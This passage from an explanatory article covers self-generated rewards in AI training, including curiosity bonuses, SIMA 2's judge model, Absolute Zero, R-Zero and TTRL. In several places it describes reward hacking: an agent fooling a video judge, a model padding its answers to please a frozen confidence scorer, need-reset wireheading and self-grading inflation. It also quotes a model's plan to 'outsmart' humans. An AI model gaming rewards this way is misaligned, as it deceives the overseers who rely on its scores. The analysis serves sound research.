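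About three quarters of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, but they ended up no better off than the people who had chatted about hobbies. Those who followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. The gap was just as large in the control group, which suggests that it may reflect the kind of person who acts on suggestions more than the quality of the advice. A chatbot rewarded whenever someone reported that its advice had helped would get credit for that person's motivation.

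Developers can avoid this error by randomly assigning users to different versions of a model and comparing how the users are doing weeks later. This gives only one result per version, which is far too little feedback to train the model on individual answers. It would be enough to block a release like the one in April 2025, if OpenAI were willing to wait for the result.

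## Game worlds and coding problems where the agent sets its own tasks

In a video game or a programming environment, an agent sees the results of an action within seconds and can try again thousands of times, whereas a chatbot's developers may wait weeks to learn whether its advice worked. But someone still has to decide what the agent should attempt and whether it has succeeded.

### Why an open world resists a reward function

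In a game such as Minecraft, players explore a large landscape, gather materials and build whatever they like. Unlike chess, which has one goal, such a game has as many goals as players can think of, so nobody can list them all in advance and write a reward function for each.

Most of these goals also lack a test. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a Google DeepMind report on an agent that plays 3D games, explains that commercial games generally hide their internal state from outside programs. For some tasks, the researchers wrote programs that look for text on the screen, such as a message that the player has picked something up. Early versions passed the agent as soon as the text appeared, but later ones required the text to stay for several seconds where possible, to make accidental passes less likely. When no such check was practical, five people rated each video, because raters did not always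 agree.

A single general score would avoid the need for a list of tasks, but it rewards little of what people want. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) note in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that a reward of 1 for every moment of survival is enough to produce high scores in some Atari games. In Breakout, for example, a player who keeps the ball in play also breaks bricks. In an open world, the same reward would favour an agent that finds a safe hut and never leaves it. If the agent instead lost a point every moment, it would try to end the game as quickly as possible.

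### Rewarding what the agent cannot predict

Researchers have long tried to avoid defining tasks at all by rewarding an agent for reaching situations it cannot yet predict. Burda and colleagues used this curiosity bonus:

bonus = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x is the current image, a is the action and x′ is the next image. One network, φ, condenses an image into a list of numbers, and another, f, predicts the next image's list before the agent acts. The bonus is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual lists. The bonus is *fitted* in an unusual sense, because f learns to predict what the agent will see and the reward is f's error.

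Suppose the list has one number, which is 1 if a door is open and 0 if it is closed. The first time the agent pushes the door, f predicts 0, the door opens and the bonus is (0 − 1)² = 1. After some practice, f predicts 0.9 and the bonus falls to 0.01, so the agent can get a larger bonus by trying something else.

With this bonus as their only reward, agents scored higher than random play in 70 to 75 percent of 48 Atari games, depending on the choice of φ. One agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that the bonus works well because game designers show players new things as the players progress. In games where novelty and progress did not coincide, an agent trained on the bonus could do worse than a random one.

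The bonus fails when something stays unpredictable. Suppose a television in the room shows 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the bonus stays at 0.25 however long the agent watches. Once the bonus for the door has fallen to 0.01, training pushes the agent towards the television.

Burda and colleagues turned this thought experiment into a real one, using a maze of nine rooms with a reward only at the far end. Agents without a curiosity bonus never found the goal, while agents with one typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal after long training. The same failure can happen without true randomness, because a predictor that is too simple for its surroundings, or has too little information about them,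 also keeps making errors and giving the agent bonuses.

### Bonuses that ignore noise

One remedy is to reward the agent when its prediction error falls, instead of rewarding the error itself. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991, and *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) develops a recent version. The agent gets reward from the door while its error there falls from 1 to 0.01, but none from watching the television, because that error stays at 0.25.

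*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) instead rewards increases in the error and penalizes decreases. An agent gains reward when it turns towards the television but loses about as much when it looks away, so it cannot build up a large reward by watching. *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2020) changes φ so that successive random pictures produce almost the same list of numbers, which f can then predict. Other methods give a smaller reward each time the agent revisits a situation. This works in small grid worlds, but in a realistic world almost every view is new.

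*Beyond Noisy-TVs* still calls exploration around such noise an open problem. Even a perfect solution would give the agent no reason to prefer useful discoveries to useless ones. Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, call these bonuses a "band-aid" because they teach an agent about its current surroundings and may not prepare it for new ones.

Limiting the size of a self-generated bonus does not make it safe. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three "needs", for new views, for picking things up and for opening doors. The needs grew over time, and relieving them earned a reward, which could not exceed 0.75 per attempt however the agent behaved. Reaching the goal earned a separate reward, and in each of the 200 layouts tested for each task, at least one route to the goal earned more than 0.75 in total.

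Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs, a simple form of wireheading. Agents learned to get through a locked door to the goal in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the action. The best policy was to reset the needs once or twice and still solve the task, but the learning algorithm did not find it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents succeeded in every run. A reward function can therefore keep an agent from learning the right behaviour even when that behaviour earns the most reward.

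### SIMA 2's task setter and judge

A curiosity bonus cannot represent a task such as "build a shelter". SIMA 2 instead uses a language model to generate such tasks and a model that understands both language and video to evaluate the attempts.

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model, that sees the screen and operates a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of people playing and then from reinforcement learning on tasks that a program could check. The researchers then had it practise in ASKA, a Viking survival game that was not part of this training. The practice repeats four steps:

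1. A Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the game and proposes something the agent can probably achieve from there.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as a success. Its instructions tell it to consider whether the agent completed the task and whether it wasted actions.
4. The system trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts. The task setter also sees the scores, so it can concentrate on weak skills.

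The researchers adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small collection. The reward is *direct* because they did not train the judge.

To measure improvement separately from the choice of tasks, the researchers first used a fixed list of tasks, which included gathering berries, opening a workshop's menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it did so on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people with hours of experience in the game.

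The researchers then turned on the task setter. ASKA's crafting menu differs from those in the training games, and SIMA 2 struggled with the menu until the task setter gave the agent more practice. In a test, a person gave the agent step-by-step instructions for progressing through the game's sequence of technologies. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

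In another experiment, the agent practised in photorealistic city scenes generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds. Its scores on the practised tasks often rose by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge does not need to be good at the game, apparently because recognising a completed task on video, such as a lit campfire, is much easier than completing it. Two Gemini models without game training completed only 3.2 and 7.0 percent of the tasks in SIMA 2's ten training environments, but SIMA 2 could still learn from a Gemini judge's rewards.

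But an agent could still fool the judge, as a robot can fool a success detector by hiding a block behind its gripper. An agent told to put out a campfire might learn to turn away so that the fire leaves the screen. The scores on the fixed list would not reveal this, because they came from the same judge that supplied the reward. The shelter is stronger evidence because the agent had to make real progress in the game to build it.

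Errors matter most on tasks that the agent can rarely do. Suppose a judge approves 90 percent of real successes and 10 percent of failures:

| Real successes in 100 attempts | Successes approved | Failures approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 84% |

A task setter that concentrates on weak skills therefore steers the agent towards the tasks on which the judge's approval is least reliable. The setter may also move on before the agent has learned a skill if the judge mistakenly approves it, or keep assigning the same task if the judge keeps rejecting good attempts.

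### Absolute Zero and its three kinds of puzzle

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided a judge model by restricting the tasks to short programs in the language Python. Each task has a program, an input and the output that the program produces. The system hides one of the three:

| Task type | What the model sees | What it must find | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
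| Deduction | The program and an input | The output | It compares the answer with the real output |
| Abduction | The program and an output | An input that produces it | It runs the program on the proposed input |
| Induction | Some inputs and outputs, and a description | The program | It runs the proposed program on the examples, including hidden ones |

If a program doubles a number and adds 3, the deduction task might be to work out that an input of 4 gives 11. An abduction task can have several right answers. For a program that squares a number, both 3 and −3 produce 9, and either passes the Python check. The hidden examples in induction tasks discourage the model from memorising the examples it can see.

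The same language model proposes the tasks and solves them. The researchers started it with a single program that returns its input unchanged. For later deduction and abduction tasks, the model sees some of its earlier proposals and is asked for something different. Python runs each new program twice to check that it works and gives the same output both times. The recorded output serves as the answer key, so nobody has to write one. A filter also rejects programs that use certain packages capable of damaging the system.

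### Paying for tasks of the right difficulty

A task teaches the solver little if it always succeeds or always fails. The system therefore has the solver try each task several times and rewards the proposer as follows:

reward for the task = 1 − success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds

With eight attempts, the rewards would be:

| Successes | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
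| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.875 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 7 | 87.5% | 0.125 |
| 8 | 100% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues describe the proposer's reward as favouring moderate difficulty, although it is highest for a task that the solver completes in only one of eight attempts. Because of chance, the average reward is highest for somewhat easier tasks. If the solver has a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt, it will fail all eight about two times in three, and the proposer's average reward is only 0.29. At a 25 percent chance the average is 0.65, close to the maximum, and at 50 percent it is 0.50. With more attempts per task, the tasks with the highest average reward would be harder.

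The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. The proposer also gets −1 for a proposal that fails Python's checks. Both rewards are *direct*, and the system calculates the proposer's from the solver's checked results.

### Results without a set of human problems

After this training, a coding model with seven billion parameters improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests. It averaged 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems. Larger models improved more, with overall gains of 5.7 points at three billion parameters, 10.2 at seven billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

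"Zero" means that this stage of training used no human-written problems. The model had already learned from large amounts of human text and code, and some of its improvement in mathematics may come from making better use of that knowledge. The transfer from puzzles about programs to mathematics is still impressive, because none of the tasks the model set itself came from the tests.

Learning to propose tasks contributed less than learning to solve them. In an experiment with a general-purpose model of the same size, full training raised the overall average from 39.8 to 46.8, while training only the solver raised it to 45.4. Using only deduction tasks gave an average of 43.3, so task variety mattered more than training the proposer.

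*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) applies a similar method to optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest plan that meets a set of limits. Feedback comes from specialised software instead of Python. The model, OPT-Zero, averaged 81.6 percent on six sets of problems without training on expert-annotated problems. With an all-or-nothing reward for the solver, it averaged only 68.0 percent, about the same as with no solver training. A reliable check may therefore need to give partial credit for a model to learn much from it.

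### Valid tasks that teach little

Running code in Python can confirm that an answer is correct, but not that the task was worth solving. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by asking the model to build new programs from old ones. The model often wrote a program that just returned the old program's result, so the new task passed every check but was no harder than the old one.

Other programs contained variables that gave away the answer. The researchers left these in because performance fell when they deleted them. Removing comments from programs also made the results much worse, possibly because the comments acted as hints that made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable. A task that looks like cheating can therefore still be useful practice, which makes it hard to write a rule that removes only the bad tasks. Program checks have further weaknesses when an agent can reach the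 tests ("Test results and screenshots as evidence of success").

### An alarming plan for a puzzle

In a run with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers recorded what they call an "uh-oh moment". At training step 132, while planning a new task, the model wrote that the function should be absurdly complicated, with output that would be hard to work out, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

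This is less sinister in context. The instructions asked for a demanding puzzle that would serve as an IQ test, and the proposer got a higher reward when the solver often failed. A plan to outsmart the people and machines taking the test is an exaggerated version of that assignment. There is no sign that the model acted on any wider hostility.

Zhao and colleagues saw several worrying passages from this model and concluded that such systems still need oversight. That is reasonable even if this passage was only empty boasting, because the reward depends on whether the program runs and how often the solver succeeds. A hostile plan would earn the same reward as a harmless one if it led to an equally good puzzle.

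### R-Zero's questions without answers

Python can supply the answer to a puzzle about a program, but not to an ordinary mathematics question written in words. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses two copies of a language model to write and answer such questions. The Challenger writes them, and the Solver answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the answer key, and each attempt earns 1 if it matches and 0 otherwise. This self-generated reward is *direct* because it comes straight from the vote among the Solver's answers.

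The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers agree, and repeated questions reduce it. This resembles Absolute Zero's reward for difficulty, but it measures agreement instead of correctness. According to the *R-Zero* project page, three rounds of training raised a four-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.1.

The Solver's answers can also disagree because the question makes no sense. Suppose the Challenger asks for the area of a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 8. No such triangle exists, because the two short sides add up to less than the long one. If four of the Solver's eight attempts treat it as a 3-4-5 triangle and answer 6, while the others give different answers, agreement is 50 percent. The Challenger gets the highest reward, and 6 becomes the "correct" answer. In Absolute Zero, a program using the standard formula for area from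 three sides would try to take the square root of a negative number. Python's ordinary square-root function would report an error, and the proposer would lose a point.

*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that this is a common problem. A stronger model checked samples of R-Zero's questions and judged 76.5 percent valid in the first round but only 39.5 percent in the fifth. R-Zero trains only on questions with moderate agreement, and just 27.6 percent of those were valid. The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 59.5 percent of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compared wording, so it often missed the same problem phrased differently.

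To test whether invalid questions harm learning, the researchers trained one model on 1,273 questions, 507 of them invalid, and another on the same set after the stronger model had repaired the invalid ones. The model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.9 percent on seven mathematics tests, compared with 46.5 percent for the other.

R-Quest first teaches the Solver to reject invalid questions, using examples that the stronger model labelled. If more than half of the Solver's responses reject a question, the question writer gets a negative reward. A frozen copy of the original model also compares each question with eight others, and a question of the same type as any of them gets no reward. If 30 percent of the other questions are of the same type as a new question, the new one has about a 6 percent chance of passing this check.

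From the fourth round to the tenth, at least 94 percent of R-Quest's sampled questions were valid. Its mathematics score reached 51.9 in the tenth round, while R-Zero's had fallen to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2. Removing the feedback on validity made R-Quest collapse in the later rounds too, while removing the feedback on repetition caused only a slight decline. Making the repetition check stricter lowered the score, perhaps because it also removed harder versions of useful questions.

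### Choosing the task and choosing the verdict

These systems make two separate choices, which the word "self-improvement" tends to blur:

| System | Who chooses the task | What decides success |
|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 with a fixed list | The researchers | A judge model |
| SIMA 2 with a task setter | A Gemini model | A judge model |
| Absolute Zero | The model in training | Python |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model in training | A majority vote of the Solver's answers |

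A poorly chosen task does limited harm if the agent's attempt is judged correctly. Absolute Zero's trivial programs wasted practice, but answers were checked with Python, so wrong ones were not rewarded. Faulty judgments do more damage because training then reinforces the agent's mistakes, even on well-chosen tasks. The fixed-list experiment with SIMA 2 carries this risk, even though people chose every task.

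The two risks combine when both the task and the grading lack an outside check. If a question is invalid, a majority vote cannot produce a right answer. R-Quest still used a majority vote to produce its answer keys, so much of its advantage over R-Zero must have come from better questions. Even when a question is good, though, a model's most common answer can be wrong ("Confidence and majority vote as the reward").

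A task can be harmful even when the check on its success is accurate. An agent that set itself the task of deleting a company's backups, and succeeded, would be correctly rewarded. Absolute Zero's main protection against dangerous programs was a list of forbidden packages, which is workable for short puzzles. On a real computer, an agent that sets its own tasks would need limits on what it may attempt, as well as a check on whether it succeeded.

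## Confidence and majority vote as the reward

Some of R-Zero's invented questions had no right answer, so no vote could find one ("Game worlds and coding problems where the agent sets its own tasks"). A question from a mathematics competition does have a right answer, even if the developer who trains a model on it doesn't know what it is. In spring 2025, two new methods trained language models on such questions using only the models' own output. TTRL rewards attempts that agree with the model's most common answer, and Intuitor rewards confident word choices. Both came close to training on true answers, and many variants followed. A year later a group that included several of TTRL's developers tested how long such gains last. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found that they usually end in collapse. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with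 verifiable rewards.)

### Rewarding the most common answer

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because it trains a finished model on the questions of a test without the answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had the model attempt each question 64 times and scored the attempts with the same *direct* reward as R-Zero:

reward = 1 if the attempt's answer matches the most common answer, otherwise 0

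A mathematics model with seven billion parameters improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9 percent, although its score on graduate-level science questions fell slightly. On one of the tests, the gains were close to those from training on the same questions with the correct answers.

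This is surprising, because the vote initially picked the right answer to only 37 percent of the AIME problems. Yet 92 percent of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". A wrong attempt should earn 0, and it does whenever it differs from the voted answer, even if that answer is also wrong. Most wrong attempts got the right reward because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6 percent of them.

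The 92 percent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the untrained model was right only about 13 percent of the time. A rule that gave every attempt a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87 percent of the time and taught the model nothing.

### Rewarding confident word choices

Voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, avoided this requirement with Intuitor, which scores the model's confidence as it writes. Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Intuitor measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens, the score at one position is

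confidence = −(1/V) × sum of log(V × p) over all tokens in the vocabulary

where p is a token's probability. The reward, which the researchers call self-certainty, is the average of this score over the whole attempt.

With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities of 0.25 give a score of 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the score is 0.43. If the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01 instead, the score is 2.08. The formula does not take into account whether the favoured token is right. The reward is *direct*, and training favours the more confident attempts among seven at each question.

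Zhao and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems and compared several rewards:

| Reward | School mathematics | Competition mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Majority vote | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding confidence worked slightly worse than rewarding correct answers on mathematics but much better on programming, which the model had not practised. The researchers suggest that the model learned to write out its reasoning before the code.

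In another run, they measured confidence with a frozen copy of the original model. By about step 100, the model in training had learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Updating the scorer along with the model prevented this. Google DeepMind's robot researchers had frozen their scoring network so that the policy could not change it, but here the frozen scorer was easier to exploit than an updated one. With an updated scorer, though, each round of training makes the model more confident in whatever it already preferred.

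### What a vote does to the odds

He and colleagues worked out this effect for majority voting. They assume that training maximises the average reward minus β times a KL penalty, measured here from the model's previous version. If the voted answer stays fixed, the best possible policy has a known form:

new probability of an attempt = old probability × e^(reward/β) / constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Attempts that reach the majority answer have a reward of 1, so their probability is multiplied by e^(1/β) before the division. For all other attempts the multiplier is e^0, or 1. Dividing the majority's share by everyone else's cancels the constant:

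new odds of the majority answer = e^(1/β) × old odds

The odds are the majority answer's share of attempts divided by the combined share of all other answers. A 60 percent share gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With β = 1, each idealised step multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. The last two columns show the model's accuracy if the majority answer is right, and if it is wrong but all the other attempts are right.

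| Step | Odds | Majority's share | Accuracy if the majority is right | Accuracy if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 4.1 | 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 0.92 | 92% | 8% |
| 3 | 30.1 | 0.97 | 97% | 3% |

The majority's share follows the same path in both cases because the calculation doesn't use the correct answer. Real updates go only part of the way towards each idealised step, but He and colleagues prove that the share still approaches 100 percent if the most common answer never changes and every update makes some progress. They call this sharpening. In a test on four problems, with 1,024 attempts per update, the most common answer's share rose from between 7 and 15 percent to about 99 percent within 50 updates.

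The assumption that the most common answer never changes is safer with 1,024 attempts than with the eight the researchers normally used. If 60 percent of a model's attempts give one answer and 40 percent give another, a vote among eight attempts picks the less common answer about 29 percent of the time, with ties split evenly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when voted answers are reliable, and uses the reliability of the vote to estimate how sensitive training is to such chance results.

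The main experiments also used no KL penalty, so the formula gives the direction of training but not its speed. The researchers only sketch a proof for confidence rewards, and the sketch does not cover Intuitor's reward. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows under simplifying assumptions that Intuitor's reward also makes a model's choices less varied.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

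To see what happens over a long run, He and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned from majority votes and another from true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the majority-vote version initially matched or beat the other. Then its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising.

The researchers tried to prevent the decline by changing the training settings. Adding a KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps. Taking more attempts per question made training collapse sooner, even though it should make the vote more reliable. Training collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer survived a full pass through the problems. The researchers attribute this to a larger vote strengthening the push towards the majority. Even with the most stable settings combined,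 the model collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes. A larger model, with four billion parameters, collapsed sooner than the smaller one.

Sharpening also reduces the number of lucky hits, where a reward is correct even though the majority answer is wrong. Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard problem, 17 give the most common answer, which is wrong, 5 give the right answer, and 78 give other wrong answers. Majority vote wrongly rewards the 17 and wrongly gives the 5 no reward, but it is correct to give the other 78 no reward. Once sharpening makes 97 attempts give the same wrong answer, at least 97 of the 100 rewards are wrong.

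The theorem alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. If every question kept its original majority answer, accuracy would level off at the share of questions on which that majority was right. Accuracy can fall well below its peak only if the model starts getting questions wrong that it used to get right, presumably because habits it learned on questions with a wrong majority answer affect how it answers other questions.

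*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that fits this account. In its training runs, the share of majority-vote answers that were correct kept falling before the model's performance dropped sharply. Performance stayed stable when questions with wrong majority answers were left out of training. A developer without the correct answers could not identify those questions, and would also struggle to know when to stop training, because the reward is highest after the model has gone wrong.

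### Drift, brevity and repetition

He and colleagues compared five self-generated rewards and saw three patterns of failure. Majority voting and Intuitor's measure declined gradually and lasted longest.

A reward equal to the probability of the whole attempt led to very short answers. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so every extra token lowers it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token attempt scores 0.35 and a 100-token attempt scores 0.00003. The model can therefore get a higher reward by leaving out its reasoning.

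Averaging over the tokens removes this length penalty but rewards padding. The other two rewards were averages of this kind, and both led to repetition. For example, an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has an average log-probability of −0.69. If the model then adds 80 repeated tokens, which are so predictable that each has a probability of 0.99, the average rises to −0.15 even though the answer is no better.

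### What the early gains consist of

A model could improve early on by correcting its mistakes or by more consistently giving the answers it already favoured. To tell these apart, He and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model on single problems, using average log-probability as the reward instead of a vote. In 22 of 25 runs, the model only became more confident in its original answer, whether right or wrong. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right in two runs and from right to wrong in one.

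In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on majority votes and tested it with eight attempts per problem. Average accuracy per attempt rose from 25.7 to 33.0 percent, but the chance that at least one of the eight was right fell from 54.8 to 47.1 percent. Training on true answers instead raised the two figures to 38.9 and 55.5 percent. Training on majority votes therefore removed some of the unusual attempts that had solved hard problems.

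Zhang and colleagues trained several models on confidence rewards and found that most improved for about 20 steps before declining, some to below their starting level. The improvement came mainly from following instructions better, such as giving answers in the required format, rather than from better mathematics. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little. As training continued, the models less often used words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to mark where a model reconsiders a step.

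TTRL's own results may show the same effect. Before training, a small mathematics model solved 26 percent of the easiest problems in one collection but 36 percent of those of medium difficulty, so something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and the model solved 71 percent of these problems. On the hardest problems, it improved only from 22 to 39 percent.

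But TTRL did more than make the original votes more consistent. Before TTRL, a seven-billion-parameter model's most common answer out of 1,024 was right for 50.8 percent of the problems in one competition set. After training, He and colleagues report, a single attempt was right 68.1 percent of the time. That would be impossible if every question had kept its original majority answer, so training on some questions must have corrected the vote on others.

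### Small sets of questions

He and colleagues observed this kind of transfer directly. They trained a model separately on each of six problems for which its most confident attempt was usually wrong. The model became surer of its mistakes, yet its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The test is narrow because those two problems were the ones that had also changed to right when the model trained on them directly. Almost any sharpening may have been enough to bring out an answer the model was already close to giving.

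The number of training problems mattered more than whether the majority answers were right. In runs of 600 steps, models trained on 32 or 128 problems remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. The researchers repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems, using three random selections of problems for each size. In an extreme case, they chose 32 problems on which nearly all the majority answers were wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong, but the model still improved on two sets of competition problems.

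Their explanation is that a model can memorise 32 answers with small, local changes, while hundreds of questions force it to change its general behaviour. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32. The case where every label was wrong also suggests that much of the benefit comes from learning to answer clearly and decisively, since the model could hardly have learned mathematics from those labels.

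This makes TTRL's original use its safest. A model trained on the 40 problems of a single competition improved on them and on a second competition without collapsing. A company could adapt a model to a small batch of customers' questions in the same way and then discard the changes. But if the model's majority answer to a question was wrong, it would probably give customers the same wrong answer with more confidence.

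### Collapse as a forecast

Some models can train on self-generated rewards much longer than others before collapsing, and He and colleagues use this difference to predict how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. They train the model on majority votes, with settings that speed up the collapse, and record the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the rewards are still correct. Seven models from three families lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer tended to gain more from training on true answers, and the time to collapse predicted these gains better than a common method based on repeated attempts without training. The test used less than a fifth as many tokens as training all seven models on true answers.

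This makes sense if models last longer when their confident answers are usually right, because such models also produce more good attempts for true rewards to reinforce. But the seven models fall into two clusters, since three collapsed by step 22 and four lasted past step 110, so the result may partly reflect differences between model families. The researchers also say the test needs no true answers, but they define collapse by comparing voted rewards with true ones. A developer without answers would have to recognise collapse from some other sign.

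### Repairing the vote

Most proposed fixes try to stop a wrong majority from receiving full credit. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards information about the less common answers, one of which may be right. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes accepting a voted answer only when agreement is strong, and using the attempts to identify answers that are probably wrong. A strict agreement threshold helps when the model is uncertain, but not when it is confidently wrong. As training makes the model's answers more consistent, more of its mistakes will pass the threshold.

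Tan and colleagues added artificial errors to true rewards to test which kinds do the most damage. With the total amount of error held constant, rewarding wrong attempts hurt more than failing to reward right ones. This is a problem for majority voting, whose errors tend towards rewarding wrong attempts as training proceeds.

Their method, RLER, trains two versions of the model side by side and pools their votes, so a mistake that only one of them makes is less likely to win. It also replaces the all-or-nothing reward with a blend:

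reward = α × vote + (1 − α) × share of attempts with the same answer

The vote is 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other, and α measures the two versions' combined confidence in the most common answer. If that answer has a 60 percent share and α is 0.6, attempts that give it get a reward of 0.84 instead of 1. Attempts that give an answer with a 40 percent share get 0.16 instead of 0. RLER also trains on fewer of the majority's attempts when confidence is low, and finally merges the two versions into one model.

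RLER averaged 37.5 percent across six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 35.3 for the best rival trained without true answers, 33.7 for Intuitor and 33.0 for plain voting. Training on true answers reached 38.9. RLER also kept improving as the number of training questions grew from 8,000 to about a million. However, its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts was 52.8 percent, slightly below the untrained model's 54.8. Pooling the votes also gives no protection when both versions make the same mistake.

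An outside check can catch such a shared mistake. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes from round to round under TTRL, and uses a software tool to check answers and correct the vote. This restores some of the reliability that Absolute Zero got from Python, but only for questions a tool can help check. A model can also check and explicitly grade its own solutions (see "Models that grade their own work").

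### Buying answers to doubtful questions

Where people can find the true answers at a price, a developer can pay for a few of them. Wang and colleagues bought answers to 20 percent of the questions and measured the average score on six sets of mathematics problems:

| True answers used | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (majority vote) | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
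| 20 percent, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20 percent, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Buying answers to randomly chosen questions brought no real gain. The CARE method uses two small neural networks to choose which answers to buy. Their inputs include the spread of the model's answers, the length of its attempts and its internal activity. The first network estimates whether the voted answer is right, and CARE keeps the votes that look most reliable. For the remaining questions, the second network estimates how much the true answer would change the training signal. CARE buys the answers that would change it most and drops the other questions.

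Obtaining the true answer to a question is most useful when the model sometimes gets that question right. If five of eight attempts share a wrong answer and the other three are right, majority vote rewards the five wrong attempts instead of the three right ones, and the true answer corrects this. If all eight attempts are wrong, the true answer gives each of them a reward of 0. This removes a misleading reward, but the model still has no correct attempt to learn from.

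Some of CARE's advantage comes from dropping questions. A comparison method chose questions by the actual change in the training signal, which can be calculated only when every answer is already known. With the largest model, this method scored 39.5 percent, below CARE's 43.6, because it still trained on all the unreliable votes. The simpler methods for choosing which answers to obtain also did better when they trained only on those answers and ignored the votes.

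## Models that grade their own work

Votes and confidence scores are by-products of a model's answers. Developers can also ask a model to grade each of its answers and use the grade as its reward. The model can then increase its reward by raising its grades without improving its answers.

### From rats to delusion boxes

This is wireheading in its simplest form. The name comes from an experiment that James Olds and Peter Milner published in 1954. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) reports that the rats soon became addicted to pressing a button that stimulated their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a machine equivalent, the "delusion box". An agent inside it controls its own observations, so it can see whatever earns the most reward, regardless of what happens outside.

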